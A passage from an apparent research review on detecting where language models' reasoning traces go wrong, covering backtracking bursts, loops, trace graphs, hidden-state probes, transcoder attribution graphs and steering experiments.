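The size of the effect is uncertain, because all the traces ended in a wrong answer. Bachmann and colleagues' proof that the average continuation value of correct traces never falls also implies that the average for wrong traces never rises. Cutting almost any stretch from the end of a wrong trace's prefix would therefore tend to help, and Feng and colleagues don't report what happens when they remove a successful stretch of the same length. The table contains some evidence that failed branches lower the value more than other stretches do. The value changed little between the end of the first failed branch and the start of the last (from 20.9% to 23.8% for DeepSeek-R1, and from 28.1% to 27.3% for GPT-oss-120B),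 then fell sharply over the last branch. But traces with only one failed branch make this comparison less clear.

The "kept" versions also stop where the failed branch ends, so some may stop before the model explicitly abandons it. They are therefore a weaker test of Feng and colleagues' claim that a failed branch keeps doing harm after the model backtracks.

### Bursts of backtracking

In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) studied when models backtrack in their reasoning. They collected 6,000 traces from Qwen3-8B, 100 for each of 60 AIME problems. The same model, with thinking switched off, then scored each line from 0 to 100 for backtracking. Lines above a chosen threshold count as backtracks, and consecutive backtracks that start no more than 500 words apart belong to the same burst. For example, backtracks at words 4,000, 4,300 and 4,700 would form one burst,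 and another at word 6,000 would stand alone.

Backtracking alone did not indicate a wrong answer. At thresholds of 20 to 40, at least 93% of correct traces contained a backtrack, and the first one typically came earlier than in wrong traces (at about 2,000 words rather than 3,000 on AIME 2024). Wrong traces had more bursts of two or more backtracks, averaging 4.8 on AIME 2024 at a threshold of 20, compared with 1.9 for correct traces.

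Length accounts for most of that difference. The median wrong trace had 14,898 words and the median correct one 5,752, so both had roughly one burst per 3,000 words. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi therefore also compared traces at the same relative position. In the last twentieth, backtracks made up 21% to 25% of lines in wrong traces and 4% to 5% in correct ones.

Wrong traces do backtrack more near the end, but this may be a symptom of not having found a solution. A model that has found one usually ends its trace by writing it up, while a model that hasn't is still searching. The comparison also pools easy and hard problems. Wrong traces had more bursts in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark in the study, although the gap was small on science questions.

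### Loops and stagnation

*TRACES*, by Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026), labels each step with one of 13 types and measures two kinds of repetition. In a loop, the model goes from checking or concluding back to restating the problem or recalling a definition, then returns to checking or concluding. Stagnation is the longest run of steps of the same type. The table gives averages for 1,000 competition mathematics problems.

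| Model | Loops, correct | Loops, wrong | Stagnation, correct | Stagnation, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.8 | 9.3 | 5.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 4.7 | 13.8 | 5.4 | 6.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 6.4 | 15.9 | 5.9 | 7.0 |

Neither measure controls for length, although a longer trace has more chances to loop and to contain a long run. Difficulty is also a confounder, since 59% of the 8-billion-parameter model's wrong traces came from the hardest of five levels, compared with 26% of its correct ones. There are also few wrong traces, with only 33 from QwQ-32B. Loops may still be informative, but we can't tell from these averages whether loops indicate anything more than a long trace on a hard problem.

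### Concentrated and diffuse reasoning

A measure from Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) depends less on length. They had models solve grid puzzles such as Sudoku and turned each trace into a graph of claims, which a program could check against the puzzle. They then calculate how reasoning "flows" through the graph. One unit of weight starts out divided equally among the claims that depend on no others. At every claim, the weight splits equally among the links that lead onwards. The entropy H of the weight passing through the claims is low if most of it goes through a few claims and high if it spreads over many. Efficiency is

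η = (log V − H) / (log V − log C)

where V is the number of claims in the trace and C is the smallest number that specifies the solution. Suppose that a trace makes 100 claims and the solution needs 20. If the weight spreads as widely as it would over 50 equally important claims, H = log 50 and η is 0.43. Spreading it evenly over all 100 would give 0, and over just 20 would give 1.

More efficient traces had a higher share of true claims, and their first error came deeper in the graph. Efficiency didn't correlate significantly with token count, so length doesn't explain these results. Puzzle difficulty still might explain them, since a harder puzzle could produce both scattered reasoning and more false claims.

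### Signals available before the answer

Most of these methods need a finished trace. LCoT2Tree starts with an outline of the whole trace, Feng and colleagues drew their graphs after the trace was complete, and any measure of relative position requires the final length. CoT2Graph could in principle analyse a partial trace, but comparing every pair of steps took over two minutes per trace on a consumer graphics card, with an average of 62 steps per trace. Bursts, loops and runs of similar steps are much easier to count while the model is still writing.

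Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested whether bursts can identify failing traces early. Their classifier uses only the text up to a fixed point and drops traces that seem likely to fail. The table compares the classifier with simple length limits, listing results for AIME 2024 first and AIME 2025 second.

| Rule | Accuracy after dropping | Traces dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every trace | 73.2% / 64.5% | 0% / 0% |
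| Bursts in the first 2,000 words | 73.5% / 64.5% | 22% / 27% |
| Bursts in the first 8,000 words | 73.9% / 64.1% | 43% / 45% |
| Bursts in the first 12,000 words | 79.4% / 69.3% | 27% / 35% |
| Bursts in the finished trace | 77.8% / 68.0% | 47% / 56% |
| Drop traces over 12,000 words | 80.6% / 71.7% | 30% / 39% |

At 2,000 and 8,000 words, dropping traces barely changed accuracy. At 12,000 words it helped, but a plain limit of the same length did slightly better. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi emphasise that their method is far better than a limit of 2,000 words, which gave accuracies of 10.0% and 6.7%. Those figures equal three and two problems solved out of 30, which suggests that problems with no remaining traces counted as failures. If so, the short limit scored badly mostly because it left problems unanswered, and the accuracies in the table may understate how well each rule identifies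 wrong traces.

*The Tell-Tale Trace* (Sourav and Balwani, 2026) compares wrong and correct traces for the same problem. The task is to decide whether any choice of true and false values for a set of variables satisfies a logical formula. A program labels each sentence as planning, assigning values, verifying, backtracking, finalising or other, then measures how often the trace returns to a recent pattern. On solvable formulas, wrong traces by Llama3-8B were more repetitive than correct traces by Qwen3-14B (0.56 against 0.45) and about half as long. Compared with correct traces by Llama3-70B, they were longer and almost equally repetitive. The difference between Llama3-8B and Qwen3-14B may therefore be largely one of writing style, and wrong traces aren't always longer than correct ones.

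A detector using such features flagged 80.2% of Llama3-8B's wrong traces before the final answer, 78.2% of OLMo2-13B's and 35.7% of Llama3-70B's. For Llama3-8B, the typical warning came 23 sentences before the answer. But Sourav and Balwani acknowledge that they didn't report how many correct traces the detector flagged or compare it with trace length alone. Without the first figure, the detection rates are hard to interpret, because a detector that flagged every trace would catch all the wrong ones. The detector's scores separated correct from wrong traces better than chance only near the end of a trace.

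The difference between early and late signals was clearest on formulas with no solution, which models often wrongly claimed to have solved. When they did, they spent more time checking candidate values and less looking for contradictions. Sourav and Balwani tested these features by measuring the probability that a wrong trace scores higher than a correct one, where 0.5 is guessing. The probability was 0.80 to 0.91 when they used the whole trace, even after they excluded features related to the answer, but only 0.51 to 0.57 when they used just the sentences before the answer.

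Much of the signal may therefore come from how the model presents its conclusion. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) guards against this by removing steps such as "Final Answer:" before measuring how a trace develops. Removing everything from the answer onwards is a stricter test of whether a wrong answer can be predicted before it appears, and on the unsolvable formulas the remaining signal was little better than chance.

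## Graphs that combine many traces

When a model answers the same problem many times, its traces overlap. For example, several may set up the same equation in different words and then continue differently. Researchers can group equivalent steps into shared *states* and treat each trace as a path through the resulting graph. In most of these graphs, a link means only that one step came right after another, not that it used the earlier step, as it would in a dependency graph of a single trace.

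A combined graph includes other steps the model might have written. If all the traces answer the same problem, differences in problem difficulty can't explain why paths through one state fail more often than paths through another.

### A graph with three states

Suppose that a model's traces for one problem pass through three states, A, B and C:

| From | To | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A | 70% |
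| Start | B | 30% |
| A | C | 100% |
| B | C | 20% |
| B | Wrong answer | 80% |
| C | Correct answer | 60% |
| C | Wrong answer | 40% |

As with a prefix, the continuation value of a state is a weighted average over what can come next:

V(i) = Σ P(i → j) · V(j)

A correct answer has a value of 1 and a wrong answer 0. Working backwards gives

- V(C) = 0.60
- V(A) = 1 × 0.60 = 0.60
- V(B) = 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.12
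- V(start) = 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.12 = 0.456

The choice between A and B is a divergence, and C is a bottleneck that every successful trace passes through. If the model always chose A, its success rate would rise from 45.6% to 60%. If it never failed after C, the rate would rise to 76%, the share of traces that reach C. A single wrong trace through A and C could show the weakness at C, but not that choosing A over B matters.

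*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) ranks the transitions in agents' runs by frequency times the associated difference in success rate. For the move from the start to B, this is 0.3 × (0.60 − 0.12) = 0.144, which is how much the model's success rate would rise if it always chose A.

The graph also gives more precise estimates from the same traces than counting successes separately for each state. Of 1,000 traces, about 300 pass through B and 36 of those succeed, which gives V(B) a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points. The calculation above also uses the 700 traces that reach C through A, which reduces the error to about 1.4 points.

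### When earlier steps matter

Combining traces in this way relies on the Markov assumption, that the next state depends only on the current one. A language model's next step depends on all the text so far, so the assumption holds exactly only if each state is an entire prefix. Long prefixes almost never repeat. Grouping steps produces states that repeat, but it discards what came before them. Guo and colleagues, who also model reasoning as a Markov chain, acknowledge that this leaves out dependencies on earlier text.

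The assumption fails when a state combines traces whose earlier steps are correct with traces that already contain an error. Suppose C is the step "Now add the two totals", and every trace arriving from B has one total wrong. Those traces always fail, while traces arriving from A succeed 65% of the time. Together they still succeed 60% of the time, so the table doesn't change and the graph still gives B a value of 0.12, when its true value is zero. The value at the start is still correct, so a graph can match the model's overall accuracy and still give every branch the wrong value.

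A researcher can check for this by comparing the success rates of traces that reach C by different routes, and split C in two if the rates differ. But splitting every state by the one before it could turn 200 states into 40,000, most with very few traces. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) merges similar prefixes instead of similar steps, which keeps more of the history but probably allows fewer merges.

How much the earlier steps matter depends on how the states are defined. In *PRISM*, Chang, Zhou and Chen (2026) sorted the steps of four reasoning models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters into setup, computation, checking and final answers. A check followed a computation 14.7% of the time overall, but 27.1% of the time when another check came just before the computation. A statistical model that predicted each step from the types of the previous two fit the traces best. Wrong traces were about four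 percentage points more likely than correct ones to go from computation to checking, and six points less likely to go from checking to computation. These comparisons pool different problems, so difficulty could explain some of the gap.

In *Taxi* (2026), by contrast, the assumption nearly held for agents checking code for vulnerabilities. Knowing which of 29 behaviours an agent was in reduced the uncertainty about the next one from about 4.2 bits to 3.3. Knowing the previous behaviour as well removed at most another 0.02 bits. But a graph that predicts the next behaviour well may not predict success, because a wrong number could leave an agent's next few behaviours unchanged and still determine the answer.

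### Grouping steps by meaning

One method for building a combined graph, semantic step clustering, starts with 1,000 traces by one model on one prompt. Its developers call such a collection a "global chain of thought". The method has three stages:

1. A program cuts each trace into chunks that express a single idea, often shorter than a sentence.
2. An embedding model turns each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program merges the most similar groups of chunks, provided that every pair in the merged group has a similarity of at least 0.75.
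3. GPT-4o-mini judges the borderline cases, and the program merges a set of groups only if the model approves most of the possible pairs.

An earlier version merged any two groups that seemed similar. This produced long chains in which each chunk resembled its neighbours but the chunks at either end had almost nothing in common, so unrelated steps ended up in the same state.

On six short puzzles, traces averaged 316 tokens and 33 states. The full graphs were still too dense to show an obvious pattern when drawn, so the developers tested whether they could use the graphs to predict how a partial trace would end.

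### Predicting the outcome of a partial trace

For each puzzle, the developers took about 100 prefixes and sampled 150 rollouts from each to measure its continuation value. They then predicted that value from the graph without any new rollouts.

The prediction avoids the Markov assumption because it doesn't use the transition probabilities. A program finds the 20 traces whose sequences of states best match the prefix and calculates what share of them were correct, giving closer matches more weight. Each matching state v adds 1 − H(v) to a trace's score, where H(v) is the entropy of the outcomes of traces that pass through v. In the three-state example, B adds 0.47 and C only 0.03, because most traces through B fail while those through C are split 60 to 40.

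The developers tuned the method on an AIME question and tested it on the six puzzles, five with gpt-oss-20b and one with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The method had the lowest average error of those they compared. Gemini 3 Pro, given the prefix and 20 sample traces, had a slightly higher average error. Giving Gemini all 1,000 traces cost about $280 for one puzzle and worked slightly worse than giving it 20.

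But the methods compared with the graph were weak. Predicting 50% for every prefix beat both Gemini without sample traces and three methods that matched the text of traces without clustering it. Those three methods did better than the graph on the least predictable prefixes, but only because they predicted 30% to 50% almost everywhere. The prefixes also came from traces already in the graph, so one of the 20 matches could be the prefix's own trace, which may have made the predictions look slightly better than they were.

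The result is modest evidence that the states preserve useful information. Splitting traces into whole sentences instead of chunks made little difference, but giving all matching states equal weight clearly increased the error.

### Grouping steps by strategy

The same developers also built much coarser graphs, using a method they call algorithmic step clustering. A strong language model reads about 100 of the 1,000 traces and lists the main strategies, with keywords for each. A program then searches every trace for these keywords and labels each stretch of text with a strategy.

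They applied it to the base-16 problem from *Thought Anchors*. One strategy is to convert the number to decimal and compare it with powers of two, and the other is to count four bits per digit and remove the leading zero. Many traces switched between the two, some of them four or more times. This fits the trace that Bogdan and colleagues resampled, where converting to decimal exposed the error.

The method also recovered structures the developers had built into test prompts. On a debugging exercise with two hypotheses, each leading to two possible checks, the graph had the expected branches. When several approaches led to the same key idea, their paths met at one state. These results suggest the labels are sensible, but the developers didn't test whether strategy graphs predict wrong answers.

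### Other definitions of a state

Other papers define states using numbers from inside the network or the probabilities it assigns to answers. *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) models transitions between clusters of step embeddings. *Topology of Reasoning* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) clusters hidden states, the numbers that a layer of the network computes for each token. *Landscape of Thoughts* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) measures how strongly each prefix favours each answer option.

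| Study | State | What each graph or plot covers | What the states predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | One of 5 clusters | A model's traces on a whole dataset | Typical order of steps; no reported test on correctness |
| Minegishi and colleagues | One of 200 clusters | One trace, using clusters shared by all questions | Differences in accuracy between models, not traces |
| Zhou and colleagues | Distances to the answer options | Many traces and questions, without clusters | Whether a trace is correct |

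Yu and colleagues studied three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics, factual and commonsense questions. For each step, they calculated a matrix from the hidden states of the step's tokens, added the matrices of all earlier steps, and used the 64 largest eigenvalues of the sum to represent the step. Each addition can raise these values but never lower them. The clusters may therefore partly separate early steps from late ones, which would produce an orderly progression regardless of the steps' content. The names they gave the clusters are also doubtful. On questions about social situations, they describe a typical path as starting with "scenario description", but in Llama's traces that cluster usually came fourth out of five.

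Minegishi and colleagues compared reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with the base models they came from. For each line of a trace, they averaged the hidden states in one layer and assigned the result to a cluster. They counted a cycle whenever the trace returned to a cluster it had left. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged about five cycles per trace, far more than its base model, and its paths also covered greater distances between clusters. On AIME 2024, larger and more accurate reasoning models had more cycles and greater distances.

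Trace length could explain much of this. With 200 clusters, any trace of more than 200 lines has to reuse a state, and reasoning models write much longer traces. Belkhiter and colleagues also compared traces by the same model and found more loops in wrong traces than in correct ones, so the results don't imply that a trace with more cycles is more likely to be correct. The two findings could both hold if stronger models revisit ideas more often in general, while each model loops more and makes more errors on the problems it finds hardest.

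### Distances to the possible answers

In *Landscape of Thoughts*, a state is a list of distances from a prefix to the answer options in a multiple-choice question. If an option is one token long, its distance is one divided by the probability the model gives it. Probabilities of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5% give distances of 2, 4, 8 and 8. The method then divides each distance by their total to get 0.09, 0.18, 0.36 and 0.36. Each trace becomes a path towards one of the options.

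Zhou and colleagues found that wrong traces tended to settle near their final answer sooner than correct ones. With one prompting method, wrong traces settled 20% to 40% of the way through, and correct ones only in the last fifth. Yet the answer option closest to a partial trace matched the trace's final answer less often in wrong traces, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that wrong traces settle on an answer early.

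They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict from these paths whether a trace was correct. Its predictions determined how much each trace counted in a vote. With 10 traces per question, the gains over an ordinary majority vote were small. With up to 50 traces on StrategyQA, accuracy exceeded 65%, while ordinary voting levelled off at about 30%.

That gap probably exaggerates how well the classifier recognises good reasoning. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions, so 30% is worse than guessing, and a classifier could improve on it just by learning that the majority answer is usually wrong. A classifier trained on algebra problems raised accuracy on StrategyQA by 4.5%, but some other transfers between datasets brought no benefit.

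### Too few states or too many

If states are too broad, a graph can hide the choice that matters. Merging A and B in the three-state example would create one state with a value of 0.456, and the divergence would disappear. Hardly any step recurs when states are too narrow, so nearly every state has a value of 0 or 1, which only shows how one trace ended.

How often cycles appear in the graph also depends partly on the number of clusters. Minegishi and colleagues found cycles in more traces when they used 50 or 100 clusters instead of 200. The reasoning model still had more cycles than its base model at every setting, so that comparison is more reliable than the number of cycles.

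Similar wording is a particular problem when locating errors. A typical embedding model produces almost identical embeddings for "5 × 9 = 54" and "5 × 9 = 45", so a program may put the wrong equation and the right one in the same state. In semantic step clustering, GPT-4o-mini decides only whether to merge more groups, so it can't undo such a mistake.

### Comparing the support for rival answers

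*Reasoning Consensus* (Parulekar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to check whether the steps in each cluster are equivalent. It combines 12 traces, three from each of four models, and links each step to its premises rather than to the step before it. A step's weight is the share of traces that contain it, multiplied by the average weight of its best-supported set of premises. For example, a step found in 8 of 12 traces, with premises averaging 0.5, has a weight of 0.33. The method selects the answer with the highest weight.

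On one tax question, the traces split six to six between the correct answer and a wrong one. The graph showed that both groups started from the same facts, but the wrong answer relied on a miscalculation of 28% of $33,217 that appeared in only two traces. The correct answer therefore received more weight.

Across seven benchmarks, the method was right 69.4% of the time, compared with 69.0% for majority voting, and used about four times as many tokens. The graphs mainly helped readers work faster. In a study with 18 people, participants using the graphs were as good at finding the central step and the point where two answers diverged as those using vote tallies (82% in both cases), but took a median of 3.4 minutes per question instead of 5.1. The weights measure agreement rather than truth, so if most traces misread the problem in the same way, the misreading gets the most support.

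## Signs of error inside the network

Reading, resampling and graphing a trace all rely mainly on the text a model writes. Researchers with access to a model's weights can also examine the numbers the network computes as it writes. If these numbers differ when the model makes a mistake, a monitor could catch errors that look plausible in the text, without running rollouts.

An internal signal can support three different claims, each of which needs its own test:

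| Claim | What a test has to show |
|---|---|
| The signal predicts failure | It separates right from wrong traces better than length, difficulty and the text do |
| The signal locates the failure | It finds the failing step better than a guess based on position |
| The signal causes the failure | Changing it changes the outcome, and comparable changes elsewhere do not |

### Hidden states and probes

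In Llama-3.1-8B, a token's *hidden state* at each of the 32 layers is a list of 4,096 numbers. A *probe* is a small classifier that learns to read some property, such as correctness, from these numbers. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability:

p(correct) = σ(w · h + b)

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to fit examples with known labels, and leaves the language model unchanged.

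Probes are usually evaluated by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a random wrong case a higher error score than a random correct one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. AUROC doesn't depend on how common errors are, so where errors are rare, a probe with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms.

### Predicting whether an answer is correct

A long trace often reaches several possible answers before the final one. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's hidden states indicate which of these answers are correct. The researchers split traces from six reasoning models at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to find and grade the answer in each piece. They then used a probe to predict whether each answer was correct from the last layer's hidden state at the end of the piece.

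Most probes had an AUROC above 0.7. The probe for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B exceeded 0.9 on AIME, though that test contained only 104 answers to 25 problems. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the AUROC was 0.80 to 0.84 on three mathematics datasets and 0.67 on logic puzzles. A probe trained on GSM8K worked almost as well on MATH, another mathematics dataset (0.80), but its AUROC dropped to 0.56 on the logic puzzles.

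Some of the signal appears before the model writes the answer. On MATH, the probe for the 8-billion-parameter model was about 65% accurate a tenth of the way through a piece and 79% accurate at the end. But about 77% of that model's answers were correct, so always predicting "correct" would have been nearly as accurate as the probe at its best. The AUROC of 0.84 is better evidence that the probe detects something useful. An early signal could also reflect the problem's difficulty, which predicts errors before the model makes any.

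The model doesn't make full use of this information. When Zhang and colleagues stopped it as soon as the probe rated an answer at least 85% likely to be correct, it wrote 24% fewer tokens, and accuracy hardly changed (88.2% compared with 88.6%).

Subhnil and colleagues tested whether hidden states contain more information than the text about whether the final answer will be correct. Their probe used hidden states from two of the later layers of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B at every step, and predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier using only eleven text features, such as sentence length and how often the model checked its work, scored 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model. The probe's advantage was statistically significant but smaller than the 0.05 minimum the researchers had set in advance. Adding the probe's score to the text features raised their AUROC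 by 0.03 to 0.04, so the hidden states contained some extra information.

The probe detected some failures better than others. The next table groups wrong traces by whether rollouts could still reach the correct answer, and shows how many the probe missed in each group. A trace counts as missed if the probe still gave it at least a 50% chance of being correct at the last step.

| Type of failure | Missed, Qwen3-4B | Missed, Qwen3-8B |
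|---|---|---|
| Never within reach | 72% | 80% |
| Recovery lost partway | 71% | 81% |
| Recoverable throughout | 49% | 47% |

The rates are high partly because of the 50% cutoff. At least 80% of all traces were correct, so a well-calibrated probe needs strong evidence before it puts a trace below 50%. A higher cutoff would catch more wrong traces but also flag more correct ones.

The gap between the last two rows remained after the researchers controlled for difficulty, length, the answer's position and the initial chance of success. It was still 12.5 percentage points for the 8B model, but only 3.7 for the 4B model. A model that can no longer recover may have settled on its wrong answer, which would make the trace look more confident.

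However, a second probe reversed this ranking. It read the same hidden states but was trained on rollout success rates as well as final answers. For the 8B model, the original probe scored traces that were no longer recoverable above recoverable ones 76% of the time, while the second probe did so only 40% of the time. The probes also differed in design, so the training labels may not fully explain the reversal. A probe's confidence depends on how researchers trained it, and a low score doesn't by itself show what kind of failure occurred.

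### Locating the failing step

Subhnil and colleagues also trained a probe to find the first unrecoverable step in a finished trace. They compared the probe with a rule that ignores the hidden states and always picks a step the same fraction of the way through the trace. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within two steps of the labelled step.

On 2,289 wrong traces by Qwen3-4B, the rule was correct 46.9% of the time, while the probe averaged 45% to 46%. The probe did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs. Five probes combined scored 2.6 points above the rule with one training setup, but showed no clear improvement with another. For Qwen3-8B, the researchers tested only a probe that estimated continuation values. It was correct 42.9% of the time, compared with 50.3% for the rule.

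The 4B probe may still have detected something besides length. In about a third of the traces, only the probe or only the rule was correct, each about equally often. Choosing the better of the two for each trace would have located about 63% of the steps.

Noise in the rollout labels also limits the probes' scores. In one check, labels based on 16 rollouts agreed with more extensive sampling 75% of the time, and labels based on 8 rollouts agreed 64% of the time. Even a perfect probe would therefore sometimes appear wrong, and nobody knows the highest score it could reach.

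The program that saved the hidden states also read some of them up to 512 tokens too early because it didn't account for padding, the filler tokens that make texts in a batch equally long. In about half of the traces, the state saved for the last step came from an earlier step. The researchers did not repeat the tests with corrected positions, but they think the noisy labels matter more than this error. The error also affected the correctness probe, so its result of 0.81 may be too low.

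Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, look for the first wrong step instead of the first unrecoverable one. They average the hidden states within each step, which turns a trace into a path with one point per step. Their idea is that an error appears as a sudden jump or turn. After reducing each point to 16 numbers, z, chosen to separate first errors from correct steps, they measure how the path moves at step t:

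velocity = z(t) − z(t−1)

acceleration = z(t) − 2z(t−1) + z(t−2)

The "teacher", one of two versions, located the first error correctly in 68.7% of cases on ProcessBench, but it can't serve as a detector because using it requires knowing in advance which steps are correct. It measures each step's distance from the average of the trace's correct steps. Correct steps therefore tend to be closer to that average because they are included in it. If only one step comes before the error, that step lies exactly at the average, whatever the hidden states contain. The 68.7% therefore probably overstates how much the hidden states reveal about errors.

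The student learns to imitate the teacher from raw hidden states and needs no labels at test time. It located 34.4% of first errors on ProcessBench, while a simple measure of the model's uncertainty about each token located 46.3%. On PRM800K it reached 92.9%, but only 9.7% when its training data came entirely from other datasets. It also failed to transfer between language models. Its accuracy was 74% to 76% when it was trained and tested on the same model's hidden states, and 27% to 35% when the models differed.

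These hidden states came from models reading solutions written mostly by other models, so they are weak evidence about what happens in a network as it makes a mistake. Alvarez and Baheri prove that their approach can locate an error if the error moves the path clearly further than the earlier correct steps did. They acknowledge that this guarantee doesn't cover errors that leave the path looking normal.

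### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A correctness probe gives a score but doesn't explain what went wrong in the computation. To study that, researchers can replace a transformer layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token's hidden state separately, with a *transcoder*. A transcoder is a network trained to approximate the MLP's output from the same input. It uses a large set of *features*, only a few of which are active at a time, so it is easier to work out what each one represents. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) contrasts transcoders with sparse autoencoders, which use similar features to reconstruct a model's activations instead of imitating a stage of its computation.

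An *attribution graph* shows how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. The strength of a link from a source s to a target t is

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is how active the source is and w(s→t) is how strongly it affects the target. A source with an activity of 3 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1.5. The nodes of an attribution graph are parts of the computation behind a single token, not steps of a written argument.

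In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) used these graphs to check steps, a method they call circuit-based reasoning verification (CRV):

1. Replace the MLP in every layer with a transcoder, which has 131,072 features and allows 128 to be active at once.
2. Build an attribution graph at the last token of each step, and keep the parts that account for most of the influence on the next token.
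3. Summarise the graph in numbers, such as how many features are active, how strongly, in which layers, and how densely they are linked.
4. Train a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the step is correct.

### How well CRV recognises wrong steps

Zhao and colleagues tested CRV on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They chose this non-reasoning model because its short solutions make individual computations easier to study. The tasks were Boolean (true-or-false) expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K. For the Boolean and arithmetic expressions, they kept a step only if a program and a larger language model agreed on whether it was correct. The GSM8K labels came from the larger model alone. The table gives the AUROC of CRV and two kinds of baseline.

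| Task | Share of steps that are wrong | CRV | Best method using output probabilities | Best hidden-state probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.2% | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

CRV beat every baseline, but the hidden-state probes were surprisingly weak, and better ones might have narrowed the gap. On Boolean expressions and GSM8K, the probes worked best on the token embeddings, which represent the words before any layer has processed them.

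Even on arithmetic, CRV would produce many false alarms. To catch 95% of the wrong steps, it would also flag 37% of the correct ones. Among 10,000 steps, it would catch 114 of about 120 errors and wrongly flag about 3,660 correct steps.

A classifier trained on one task did badly on most others, and sometimes worse than guessing:

| Trained on | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
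| Arithmetic | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| GSM8K | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| All three | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.71 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors in different tasks produce different patterns. A single classifier can learn several of these patterns, but it needs labelled examples from each task.

Measurements of how features connect in the graph contributed least to CRV's performance. On arithmetic, removing them lowered the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.91, while removing measurements of the features' activity and influence lowered it to 0.88.

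Much of the signal is also present before the model makes the error. When the researchers built the graph at the end of the previous step, the AUROC was still 0.86 on arithmetic, 0.69 on Boolean expressions and 0.70 on GSM8K. CRV may therefore partly detect that the next step is difficult. The higher scores after the step on arithmetic and Boolean expressions suggest that it also detects something about the mistake itself.

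Transcoder features also helped Subhnil and colleagues tell apart problems that were never within the model's reach and problems where it lost the ability to recover partway through. Their correctness probe had missed both kinds about equally often. Given one wrong trace per problem, a classifier using transcoder features had an AUROC of 0.72 for Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.67 for the best method that didn't use the model's internals and 0.65 for ordinary hidden states. For the 4B model, the AUROCs were 0.67, 0.62 and 0.58, respectively. The transcoder features may have had an advantage because they gave the classifier at least 40 times as many numbers as the hidden states did.

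The transcoders captured only 34% to 56% of the variation in the MLPs' output. An attribution graph describes the network with transcoders in place of the MLPs, so it can be misleading wherever the two differ. CRV also takes a lot of computation because it needs a graph for every step, and Zhao and colleagues present it as a research tool rather than a practical monitor.

### Correcting an error by changing a feature

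Zhao and colleagues also used CRV to correct two errors. In one, Llama had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly added 5 and 9, but then multiplied 14 by 7 before adding the last 7, and answered 105. CRV flagged the multiplication, and the graph showed that a feature associated with multiplying was unusually active. The researchers set that feature to zero and let the model write the step again. This time it added 14 and 7 first and reached the correct answer, 147.

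The other expression was −(5 + (4 × 9)). The model treated the minus sign as a subtraction from −1 and got −42. When the researchers strengthened a multiplication feature, the model multiplied 41 by −1 and got the correct answer, −41.

These cases show that a multiplication feature can affect whether the model multiplies, but they are much weaker evidence for the paper's broader claim that the patterns CRV detects help cause errors. The researchers chose both cases and had to know which operation the model should have used. They don't report how often such changes succeed or how often they would spoil a correct step.

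### Reading and steering the response to a wrong step

Jia and Mu tested causation on a much larger scale. They first trained probes to classify how Gemma-2-9B responded to a step they had altered, using its hidden states before, at and after the alteration. The probes detected error propagation with 86.2% accuracy, detected silent bypass with 79.4% accuracy, and distinguished propagation, bypass and self-correction with 75.3% accuracy. Always guessing the most common response would have been about 67% accurate in each of the last two tests.

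An earlier version of the three-way probe was 99.9% accurate, but its labels came from a keyword rule that partly reflected the type of alteration. When a language model supplied the labels instead, accuracy fell to 75.0%. Against 198 human labels, the bypass probe was 66.7% accurate, compared with a baseline of 60.6% for always answering "bypass". It did well on MMLU but scored below the baseline on BIG-Bench Hard, so its overall accuracy depends heavily on the mix of tasks.

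They then tried to change the model's response by *steering*, which adds a chosen direction d to the hidden state during generation:

h′ = h + α · d

The steering direction came from a probe that detected error propagation, and α set the strength and sign of the steering. Across 11,556 generations, steering did not reliably change the response at any tested strength or layer, and random directions worked no better or worse. None of the 726 continuations in which the model had bypassed the error changed to another response.

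Using eight directions at once changed 14 of 57 cases of error propagation to another response at the strongest setting. But this was the best result from 66 settings, so chance may have inflated it.

Steering may fail because a signal can predict an error without causing it. If hidden states differ between hard and easy problems, a probe can use that difference to predict mistakes, but removing the difference wouldn't make a hard problem easier. Subhnil and colleagues cite a similar result from Aojie Yuan and colleagues (2026), who could predict correctness from hidden states but did not consistently raise accuracy by steering along the same direction. Neither result rules out that the signal plays a causal role, since adding a fixed direction is a crude way to change a computation.

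### Tracing a value instead of correctness

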